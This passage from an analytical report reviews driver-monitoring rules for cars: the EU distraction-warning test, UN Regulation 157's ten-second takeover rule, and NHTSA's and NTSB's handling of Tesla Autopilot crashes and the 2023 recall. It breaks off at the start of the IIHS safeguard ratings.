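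The weak point of the EU's sequence was how little time it gave carmakers. The Commission adopted the distraction test less than a year before it applied to new vehicle types. American carmakers had called a longer period too short for seat-belt reminders. European companies did have some earlier warning, because Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) had completed a study for the Commission, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, in December 2022. Carmakers and others still had questions about how to apply the act, which the Commission answered in its *ADDW Q&A*.

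### When the car must warn

The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/…* (2023). They divide what the driver can see into three areas:

- Area 1 is the roof and anything inside the car more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a 10-degree margin around them.
- Area 3 is everything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, apart from whatever already belongs to Area 1 or Area 2.

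Only a gaze into Area 3 has to trigger a warning. The car must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. The car must show a visual warning and add a sound, a vibration or both, and it may intensify them until the driver looks up.

These limits are loose by the standard of the American research, because they allow the warning to come 1.5 seconds after the point where the 100-Car study found that risk begins to climb. At 130 km/h, a common motorway speed limit, a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. An earlier warning would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also interrupt more drivers who were about to look up anyway.

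NHTSA's guidelines advise carmakers to mount a screen so that its centre is less than about 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. Following this advice puts much of the screen above Area 3, where the EU act requires no warning however long the driver reads. A phone held up in front of the windscreen is also outside Area 3, so the act would not have required a warning for the phone position that defeated Ford's camera in the Philadelphia crash. Carmakers may add their own warnings for such cases.

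The rule on short glances at the road has a similar weakness. Under the act, a brief look out of Area 3 and back must not restart the count, but the carmaker decides how long a brief look can be, provided it allows at least 0.05 seconds. If a carmaker chose that minimum, a 0.2-second glance at the road would restart the count, as it did in San Antonio. The Commission plans to address this by covering repeated short glances. The car may also switch off the distraction warning while a driver-assistance system with suitable monitoring of its own is steering, and separate UN rules then apply.

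### How hard the test is to pass

The approval authority checks the system with at least one test driver, who looks in turn at up to 14 places in the car, such as each knee, the glove box, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver does this once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, on a track or in a simulation. The tester allows an extra half-second for measurement error, so a warning counts if it comes within 4 seconds in the faster test and 6.5 seconds in the slower one.

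If the system misses a look, the test driver looks at the same place up to two more times while doing something different. European Commission officials justified these repeats by the uncertainty in reading human behaviour. A place counts as a failure only if the system misses all three looks, but one failed place is enough for the system to fail the test.

The repeats make the test more forgiving. A system that misses one long look in five at random would miss the same place three times running in only 0.8 per cent of cases. Over 28 measurements, it would pass the whole test about 80 per cent of the time. Real errors are less random. A camera that cannot detect the eyes when a driver looks at the glove box will probably miss all three attempts, and the test is good at exposing that kind of fault.

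The test driver is also easy for the system to monitor, because the standard procedure uses someone without glasses, a hat, a mask or a beard, unless the carmaker chooses to allow them. To show that the system works for other people, the carmaker submits evidence from its own trials, including the number and demographics of the participants. The authority assesses that evidence but does not have to repeat the trials.

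### The UN versions

In March 2026 the EU's approach became available to much of the rest of the world through two new UN regulations. Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to vote for both at WP.29, one on drowsiness warnings and the other on distraction warnings. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records that the drowsiness regulation, number 182, passed by 35 votes to none. That regulation follows the EU act of 2021. WP.29 adopted the distraction regulation, number 183, at the same session, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes it as based on the EU act of 2023.

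Countries that belong to the 1958 Agreement can now use a shared test instead of writing their own, though none has to make the warnings compulsory. The test in the UN text is a first-generation one, and the Commission is preparing its successor. If the EU tightens its requirements in 2027, WP.29 will have to amend regulation 183 or leave its members with an older standard.

### False alerts

The act is much stricter about missed warnings than about false ones. It requires carmakers to design the system to minimise false alerts in real driving, but it sets no maximum rate, and the authority's test does not count them. A system that gave a false alert every few minutes could pass, though one that sounded constantly would fail because it must classify the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds before each measurement.

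This omission matters because drivers who hear too many false alerts may ignore them or turn the system off. The act requires carmakers to let drivers turn off the warning, the whole system or either one, and the system comes back on each time the driver starts the car.

Letting drivers switch off the European warning is a sensible concession after the seat-belt interlock, because the warning comes back on the next trip. But drivers who switch it off at the start of every trip get no benefit from it, and they may include the people who look away most. The act does not require carmakers to record or report how often drivers do this.

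### Cameras and privacy

A camera that points at the driver's face on every trip raises an objection about surveillance, so the EU limits what the warning system may do with the images. According to the European Commission, the system must work without identifying anyone, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a "closed-loop system". Regulation 2019/2144 also bars carmakers from passing the data to third parties and requires them to delete it immediately after processing.

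These protections are stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but they apply only to the warning system, not to the camera itself. The annexes forbid the distraction system from identifying the driver, but they do not stop a carmaker from using the same camera for another feature, such as recognising the owner and adjusting the seat. General data protection law governs that use, and a driver has no easy way to tell which feature is using the images.

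Strict deletion can also hamper crash investigations. Investigators could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's last five seconds before the crash because Ford's system had recorded his gaze. If a European car deletes such data at once, investigators may never learn whether the driver was looking down or whether the system should have warned him. A short recording that the car saves only after a crash would preserve most of the privacy and much of the evidence, but the distraction act does not provide for one.

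### What experience can show so far

The European Commission estimates that distraction causes between 10 and 30 per cent of crashes in Europe, a range too wide to give much indication of how many the warnings could prevent. The duty has applied to all new vehicles for only five months, and most cars on the road are older. Martin Krantz, chief executive of the driver-monitoring supplier Smart Eye, told Larkin that the rule will save more lives. His forecast comes from a company with a stake in the rule, which it estimates covers 15 million vehicles a year.

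Carmakers could give the Commission counts of warnings, false alerts and switch-offs from their cars, as totals that identify nobody. These would show whether 3.5 seconds is the right limit and which drivers the cameras fail to read. Because the act does not require such counts, the Commission may have to write its 2027 requirements with little more evidence from ordinary driving than it had in 2023.

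## Takeover requests and the ten-second rule

Distraction warnings in new European cars are meant to bring the driver's eyes back to the road. A Level 3 car lets the driver look elsewhere, so safety depends on how soon and how well the driver can start driving again after a takeover request. UN Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. When WP.29 adopted it in June 2020, regulators could draw on well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators, but no carmaker was yet selling a car with Level 3 driving switched on.

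### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the automation drove. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. A second group drove the same road by hand and got no warning.

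Drivers given 5 seconds reacted sooner, first braking after 2.1 seconds and first steering after 2.3 on average, compared with 3.1 and 3.7 seconds in the 7-second group. But they checked their mirrors and blind spots less and relied more on the brake, and three of them stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so the rest could have hit a car in their blind spot.

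The researchers also measured the strongest acceleration in each manoeuvre, which shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip. For drivers taking over from automation, it averaged 6.8 m/s² after a 5-second warning and 5.7 m/s² after a 7-second one. For people who had been driving all along, the figures were 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² in the same situations. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 15 and 13 members after exclusions. The experiment is better evidence that returning drivers handle a hazard badly than that any particular warning time is right.

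A fast takeover can be a bad one because the driver may grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. A driver who is short of time brakes hard to gain a moment to think, which endangers whoever is behind. A rule that rewarded carmakers for quick takeovers could therefore encourage alarms that startle drivers into acting.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Most handovers should be less urgent than one caused by a crash in the lane ahead, for instance when the car nears its motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to hand over and resume control without an emergency, while either reading a newspaper or watching the system. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds at 70 mph. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless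 cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

The slowest drivers may have been able to react sooner, since nothing forced them to hurry. But they also knew another request would come within a minute, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go hours without one. Eriksson and Stanton objected to designing for the mean or median driver. They also warned against using short lead times from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, because a rushed driver may swerve or brake harshly when there is no hazard.

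Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean misleadingly makes ten seconds look generous.

Drivers take longer to respond to a takeover request when they have more time. In one study Zhang and colleagues describe, participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while participants in another, who had a 60-second countdown, took 19.8 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Most of the studies put the same people through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time, so practice shortens the average times. The averages also leave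 out people who never responded.

Drivers holding a phone or tablet took about 1.3 seconds longer on average to respond to a takeover request. Drivers also took about 1.4 seconds longer when they could only see the request than when they could hear or feel it, though few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

The slowest responses cause the crashes. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a study of Level 3 driving, reports a mean takeover time of 3.98 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds. The slowest of its roughly 300 takeovers took 16.3 seconds, although if the times followed a bell curve, only about one in 1,750 would last longer than ten seconds. Takeover times have a long tail, and drivers who have fallen asleep are at the far end of it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot support a general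 guideline on how much time is safe.

The type of hazard also affects takeovers. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator respond to either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the type of hazard mattered more than the secondary task. This fits the finding about phones, because neither secondary task required drivers to put anything down. But because the hazard matters too, a camera watching the driver can supply only part of the information needed to judge how long a takeover will take.

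### What a sufficient time would be

Researchers agree little on the right time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the point at which the automation can no longer handle the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review of 100 articles, found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

In eight of the eleven experiments in their table, the recommended time budget is at least as long as the longest one the researchers tried. Researchers who compared 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, those who compared 4 and 8 recommended 8, and those who went up to 15 recommended 15. Regulators should be cautious with these recommendations, because such results show that the shorter warnings were too short, but not when extra time stops helping.

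Useful warning time probably has an upper limit too. Liang and colleagues argue that beyond some point more time no longer makes takeovers safer, and that a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long a given driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer. In the studies they tabulated, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6 seconds, a total of nearly nine seconds.

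The adaptive approach makes sense in theory, but it would be hard to test for type approval. The car would have to predict how a driver who may not have touched the wheel for an hour would behave, and an authority would have to check that prediction for drivers it has never observed. A fixed minimum is cruder, but a tester can verify it with a stopwatch.

Regulation 157 does not explain why the limit is ten seconds. The figure is consistent with a 2017 survey of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, which concluded that ten seconds is adequate but that the driver's state and the situation also matter.

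### What happens after a request

The regulation is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h.

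The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the amended text, distinguishes events that the car knows about in advance from those it does not. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that, if the driver ignores it, the car will have stopped before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence then runs as follows:

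- **At once:** The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off films, games and anything else unrelated to driving on its own screens.
- **Within 4 seconds:** The request becomes more insistent and, if the car is moving, includes a warning that the driver can feel.
- **After 10 seconds or more:** If the driver has not taken over, the car begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
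- **After the stop:** The system switches itself off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start.

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum, so a maker may give the driver longer before the car begins to stop. However, if the car or the system fails severely, the car may begin to stop immediately. The restart requirement applies once the minimum risk manoeuvre has begun, even if the driver takes over before the car has stopped. A driver who responds to the request before the manoeuvre begins can switch the system on again during the same trip.

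The regulation is also meant to prevent the hasty takeovers that Gold and colleagues saw. During a request, the system hands over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. Braking briefly with no hand on the wheel slows the car but does not switch off the steering. The car also may not switch automatically to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure who is in control.

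### Ten seconds on the road

A car covers very different distances in ten seconds at the original and present speed limits. The distances in the table are calculated assuming the car holds its speed until the stop begins and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Distance while stopping | Total | How far ahead the sensors must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
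| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

(The first row's parts add up to 201 before rounding.)

The last column shows that ten seconds cannot be the time a driver has to avoid an obstacle. At 130 km/h, a car that detects a blocked lane 150 metres ahead reaches it in 4.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, a car that detects it 46 metres ahead reaches it in 2.8 seconds. If avoiding the crash depended on the driver, these cars would give less warning than Gold and colleagues gave their participants.

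The regulation therefore requires the car to handle the emergency. It must keep driving throughout the request, and it must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed. The required sensor ranges are based on braking at 5 m/s², which stops a car travelling at 130 km/h in about 130 metres and leaves some 20 metres, or half a second, for the system to react. The car may have stopped before the ten seconds run out, in which case the driver can take over without hurrying. Ford's Level 2 system in San Antonio, by contrast, ignored stationary vehicles at motorway speed and left them to the driver.

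This protection has limits. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but at higher speeds it only needs strategies to reduce the chance of a collision. The regulation also accepts that a car may not be able to avoid every sudden obstacle. Still, the division of work between car and driver is sound. Bainbridge argued that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and the regulation requires engineers to provide one before the driver is given ten seconds to take over.

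### Checking that the driver is available

A takeover request only works if someone is there to respond, so the car must monitor whether the driver is present. If the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also monitor for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach.

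At least two such signs must each have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car gives a distinct warning and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issues a takeover request.

These allowances can add up to 55 seconds. Suppose a driver gives two signs of being awake and then falls asleep. A car that used all the time the rule permits would take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and wait another ten before it began to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in that time. That may be tolerable while the automation is working well, since it is still doing the driving. The danger is that roadworks or a sudden fault may require a takeover in the first 30 seconds, when the car still classes the sleeping driver as available.

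The signs are also weak evidence of readiness. A person who blinks and moves may still have a laptop on their knees or be arguing by text message. The regulation requires makers to show that the car can detect a driver who is available and in a suitable position, but a system can verify wakefulness far more easily than readiness to drive. Huysamen and colleagues reported this difficulty to the European Commission in 2021, a few months after the regulation took effect.

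### Why faster cars must be able to change lane

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), WP.29 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h in June 2022, in a package that also covered lane changes, emergency vehicles and data collection. The change took effect in January 2023. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre and its sensors can detect objects far enough ahead.

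The original limit suited traffic jams, where the surrounding vehicles are also slow. In free-flowing traffic, a car that stops in its lane is an obstacle. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but 185 metres from 130 km/h. Some drivers will notice the stopped car too late, as the driver behind the Honda in San Antonio did. A car that can change lane may be able to reach the hard shoulder instead.

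The UN text gives the stopping car more freedom to change lanes than it gives an overtaking car. The stopping car may start a lane change that makes an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. It must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before moving across, so that others have time to notice. While it moves across, it must use its indicators instead of its hazard lights.

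None of this guarantees a safe place to stop. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be in its own lane if there is no shoulder or the next lane is full. WP.29 also kept the minimum takeover period at ten seconds when it raised the speed limit, although a car at the new maximum covers more than twice the distance in that time as at the old one. This is defensible because people do not need more seconds to put down a book at 130 km/h than at 60. But they must then make sense of faster traffic, and a mistake does more harm.

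### What the rule left to makers

Regulation 157 sets fixed numbers for things that an authority can time or measure, and leaves open how to meet its other requirements. For many of those, the manufacturer proposes a solution, and a technical service (an independent body that tests vehicles for the authority) judges the evidence.

The maker lists the kinds of situations in which its car will ask the driver for help. It chooses which signs of driver availability to combine and documents its reasons. It also decides how hard and for how long a driver must turn the wheel to override the system, and which failures are severe enough for an immediate stop. It may replace the prescribed visual signals with others that drivers notice equally well.

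This division has let cameras improve without an amendment for every new model, but it also means that two approved cars can behave differently. One may issue a takeover request in light rain while another keeps driving, and a person who switches between them has to learn how each behaves.

The rule's largest gap is handheld devices. The car has to shut off a film on its own screen, but it has no control over the same film on a phone. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices slow takeovers markedly, and they advised against permitting them wherever a takeover might be urgent. The regulation leaves their use to national traffic law, so it controls only the car's built-in screen, which the driver can abandon more easily than a phone.

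### The driver's duties in Germany and the United Kingdom

National law sets the consequences for a person who ignores a takeover request. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the traffic while an approved system is driving. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay after a takeover request. The same duty applies without a request when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended.

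German law therefore does not entitle the driver to wait ten seconds before taking over. A court could find that someone who finished reading a chapter before taking the wheel had waited too long, even though the car had not yet begun to stop. The duty to notice obvious circumstances is harder to reconcile with permission to look away, because a faded lane marking would not be obvious to a driver who is reading, though a burst tyre would be.

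The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When the car issues a takeover request, the protection continues for a set transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare to drive. After that, the user-in-charge is responsible again, even if they have not taken the wheel. Other duties, such as insuring the car, remain with the user throughout. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

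The British approach fits the takeover research better because it does not expect a driver who is allowed to stop watching to notice trouble unaided. However, a driver who falls ill during the transition period may regain legal responsibility while unconscious, and prosecutors and courts would have to handle such cases sensibly.

Under either law, the timing of the request can decide who was at fault. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs each request, its cause, the takeover and the start of any minimum risk manoeuvre. The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second, which is enough to matter in a dispute over the ten-second rule.

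### The Level 3 cars that reached buyers

Audi designed a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its 2017 A8 but never activated it for customers, and gave up on it in spring 2020, shortly before WP.29 adopted the regulation. Honda was the first to put a Level 3 car on the road, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan in March 2021 with a system for congested motorways.

Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021 and began selling it in May 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW followed with a system for the 7 Series in 2024. Both worked only up to 60 km/h at first. Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025, still well below the 130 km/h the UN rule allows. It left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, after few customers had wanted it at the price.

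The low speed limit probably hurt early sales, since a system that works only in motorway jams is of little use to most drivers. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because makers could have sold systems that work at much higher speeds from 2023 and did not hurry to do so. A Level 3 car needs sensors and backup systems that can handle an emergency without the driver, and its maker takes on more responsibility when something goes wrong. A hands-free Level 2 system offers some of the same comfort more cheaply and leaves the driver responsible.

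### Whether the rule came too early

Regulation 157 was written before there was a settled product or a crash record to draw on. Under the timing test, that would be a serious objection if the rule imposed a duty on every car, but it applies only to makers who choose to sell the feature. Under type approval, those makers generally needed the rule before they could sell the feature at all. Audi's experience suggests that the rule came late for at least one company.

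The regulation has also avoided the usual fate of a premature mandate. WP.29 began with slow traffic, raised the speed limit two years later and has since made smaller corrections. For example, a 2025 amendment limited ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until September 2027, countries must keep accepting approvals issued under the original version before September 2023, so makers have had time to adapt. The regulation has become less relevant mainly because makers have turned to Level 2, and better drafting could have done only a little to prevent that.

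The regulation on automated driving systems that WP.29 approved in June 2026 is more flexible. It centres on a safety case, so a maker whose car relies on a standby driver must argue from evidence that its handovers are safe. This allows the adaptive timing that Liang and colleagues want, but it makes the authorities' job harder, because they must judge each maker's argument about human behaviour without a single number to compare it with.

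It was reasonable to write Regulation 157 before the products existed, but its ten-second figure is still provisional. An error in that figure would do less harm than in a Level 2 car, because the automation keeps driving during the wait and stops the car if nobody responds. The availability test deserves less confidence, because a sleeping driver can pass it for up to half a minute. Manufacturers could help settle both questions by pooling the takeover times stored in their cars' recorders. But so few Level 3 cars have been sold that even complete records would contain few of the rare, very slow responses that matter most.

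## Driver monitoring in the United States without a federal standard

Level 3 cars remain rare, but by the end of 2023 about two million Teslas with a Level 2 system were on American roads. No federal standard specifies how cars from Tesla or any other maker must check that the driver is watching the road. The NTSB has pressed for better monitoring since 2017, while NHTSA has relied on research, crash reports and recalls.

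### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, while its Level 2 system, Autopilot, steered and held the speed. A truck turned left across its path, and neither the car nor its driver braked. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed.

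The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which came from overreliance on the automation. It also faults Autopilot's design. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on limited-access roads, but the system worked on any road with adequate lane markings, including the one where the crash happened.

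Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds. The longest stretch without detected hands was nearly six minutes. The car displayed a warning to hold the steering wheel seven times, and followed it with a chime six times. Above 45 mph, the first warning could come after one to five minutes without detected hands. At lower speeds, the car gave no hands-off warning except on some curves.

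### What steering torque measures

A sensor in the steering measures torque, the turning force the driver applies to the wheel, and the weight of the driver's hands is enough to register. Autopilot treated this torque as a sign that somebody was supervising and restarted its timer. The method is cheap because electric power steering needs a torque sensor anyway.

Steering-torque sensors can miss distracted drivers and warn attentive ones. Someone can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight hung on one side of the rim produces much the same signal as a hand. An attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly, or pulls equally on both sides, may register no force and get an unnecessary reminder. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task.

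Cadillac's Super Cruise, on the 2018 CT6, already used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head, and Toyota had put eye tracking in Lexus cars. But Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo sold Level 2 cars that, like Tesla's, monitored drivers through steering-wheel torque.

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that six carmakers find a more effective way to sense the driver's engagement and restrict each system to the conditions they had designed it for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those restrictions. Tesla had updated Autopilot a year earlier. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two or three minutes, and a driver who drew three warnings lost the steering function for an hour or until the next restart. Between 8 and 45 mph, however, ten minutes could pass before the first warning. NHTSA had separately investigated the Williston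 crash and closed the investigation without finding a defect.

### Mountain View and NHTSA's reply

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concludes that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and that the car's ineffective driver monitoring made it easier for him to stop paying attention.

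Tesla defended its system in a statement reported by Fortune (2019), saying that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings and that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. That comparison is weak evidence about monitoring, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA set a driver-monitoring standard in two steps. NHTSA would first work with SAE International on performance standards that minimise driver disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse (H-20-3). It would then require every new Level 2 car to meet them (H-20-4). This order was sensible because the standards would be written before cars had to meet them. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for safety defects.

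NHTSA (2020) replied on 22 June that it was still researching how well monitoring systems identify inattentive and impaired drivers. It said that it had a liaison on the relevant SAE committees and would "consider potential actions after this important work is complete". The letter set no date for that work. NHTSA also said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted.

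NHTSA was much firmer about the older request to verify that Level 2 systems work only where they should. It gave these reasons:

- The relevant conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and a test of one can interfere with a test of another. A system that runs only on mapped roads, for example, will not run on a test track.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and makers change them after sale through software updates.
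- A standard that met the legal tests and covered every system on the market would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible" to write.
- The work would take a lot of resources and probably would not change the available technology.

These are good objections to a single test of operating conditions, but weaker ones to a test of driver monitoring. A tester can ask a driver to look at their knees in any Level 2 car, whatever roads it is mapped for. NHTSA also argued that Level 2 systems inherently rely on a fully attentive driver to manage the conditions. But after both crashes, the NTSB complained that the cars had let drivers stop paying attention.

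### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA's first binding step on Level 2 systems was to collect data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), issued on 29 June 2021, required named companies to report certain crashes. For Level 2 cars, NHTSA requires a report if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and one of the following applies:

- someone died or went to hospital;
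- an airbag deployed;
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The 30-second window stops a maker from leaving out a crash because the driver, or the system, switched the automation off just before impact.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, effective August 2021, May 2023 and June 2025. The latest version gives companies five days to report instead of one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned a rule to make it permanent. A 2026 notice from NHTSA still describes the reporting duties as current.

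Investigators can use the reports to spot a problem, but not to determine which maker's system is safest. NHTSA warned when it first released the data that the counts aren't adjusted for how many cars a company has sold or how far people drive them. Companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically also learn of more crashes than companies that wait for complaints. In 2017 the NTSB asked for reports of the miles driven with automation on, which would have made it possible to calculate crash rates, but the order doesn't require them.

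### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, fourteen months after saying that none was warranted. Teslas using the system had hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that by the following year the agency had found 11 crashes in which data showed that the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and so counted as engaged under torque sensing, but took no evasive action in the final two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the collision, and four of them never gave one.

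By the time Tesla agreed to a recall, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Of these, 510 came from the reporting order. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
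| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Crash was unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 15 of the 29 fatal crashes from its analysis for the reasons in the table, so the total overstates Autopilot's role. The 13 fatal frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are a better measure of it.

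For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. In a set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though they had met Tesla's engagement checks.

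The sample contains only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers on Autopilot noticed a hazard in time. Tesla also didn't know of every crash. Its cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device fired, which happens in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA therefore relied on whether each crash was avoidable and on a comparison with other makers' systems, rather than on crash rates.

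In that comparison, Tesla stood out for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. Autopilot also gave drivers who wanted to stay involved a reason not to touch the wheel, because it resisted their steering and switched its own steering off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

### A recall without a pass mark

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, covering every US car with any version of Autopilot. Its filing conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts:

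- a setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, so that accidental steering by the driver switches off the cruise control too;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly has to cut off;
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

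In April 2024 NHTSA closed the defect investigation and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. Engineers at its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. With the camera covered, the car presumably went back to measuring attention through the steering wheel. The one-pull setting was also off by default in updated cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

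Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. Some crashes would occur even with a good remedy, so twenty crashes do not prove him right. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which is needed to compare crash rates.

Recalls are a poor substitute for a standard. This recall came more than two years after the investigation opened and seven and a half years after the Williston crash, and it applied to only one company. NHTSA also had no test that the repaired cars had to pass. With a standard, engineers could have checked the new software against a fixed limit before two million cars received it, instead of looking for signs of failure afterwards.

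### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. To score well, a system must do the following:

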